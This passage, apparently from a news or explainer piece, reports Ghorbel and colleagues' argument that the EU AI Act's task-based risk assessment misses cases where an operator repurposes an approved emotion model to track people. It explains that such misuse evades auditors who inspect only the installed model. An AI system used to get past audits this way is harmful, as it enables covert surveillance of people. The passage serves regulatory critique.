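Ghorbel and colleagues see this as a problem for regulation such as the EU's AI Act, which they say judges a model's risk by the task it was trained for. In their example, an operator uses an approved emotion model to track people, and every defence here that relies on the owner's cooperation fails. The operator could also run ordinary face-recognition software on the same camera, probably with better results. But using the hijacked model makes the tracking harder to detect, because an auditor who inspects the installed model will find exactly what the vendor supplied. To catch the misuse, the auditor would have to examine what the operator stores and does with the model's outputs.
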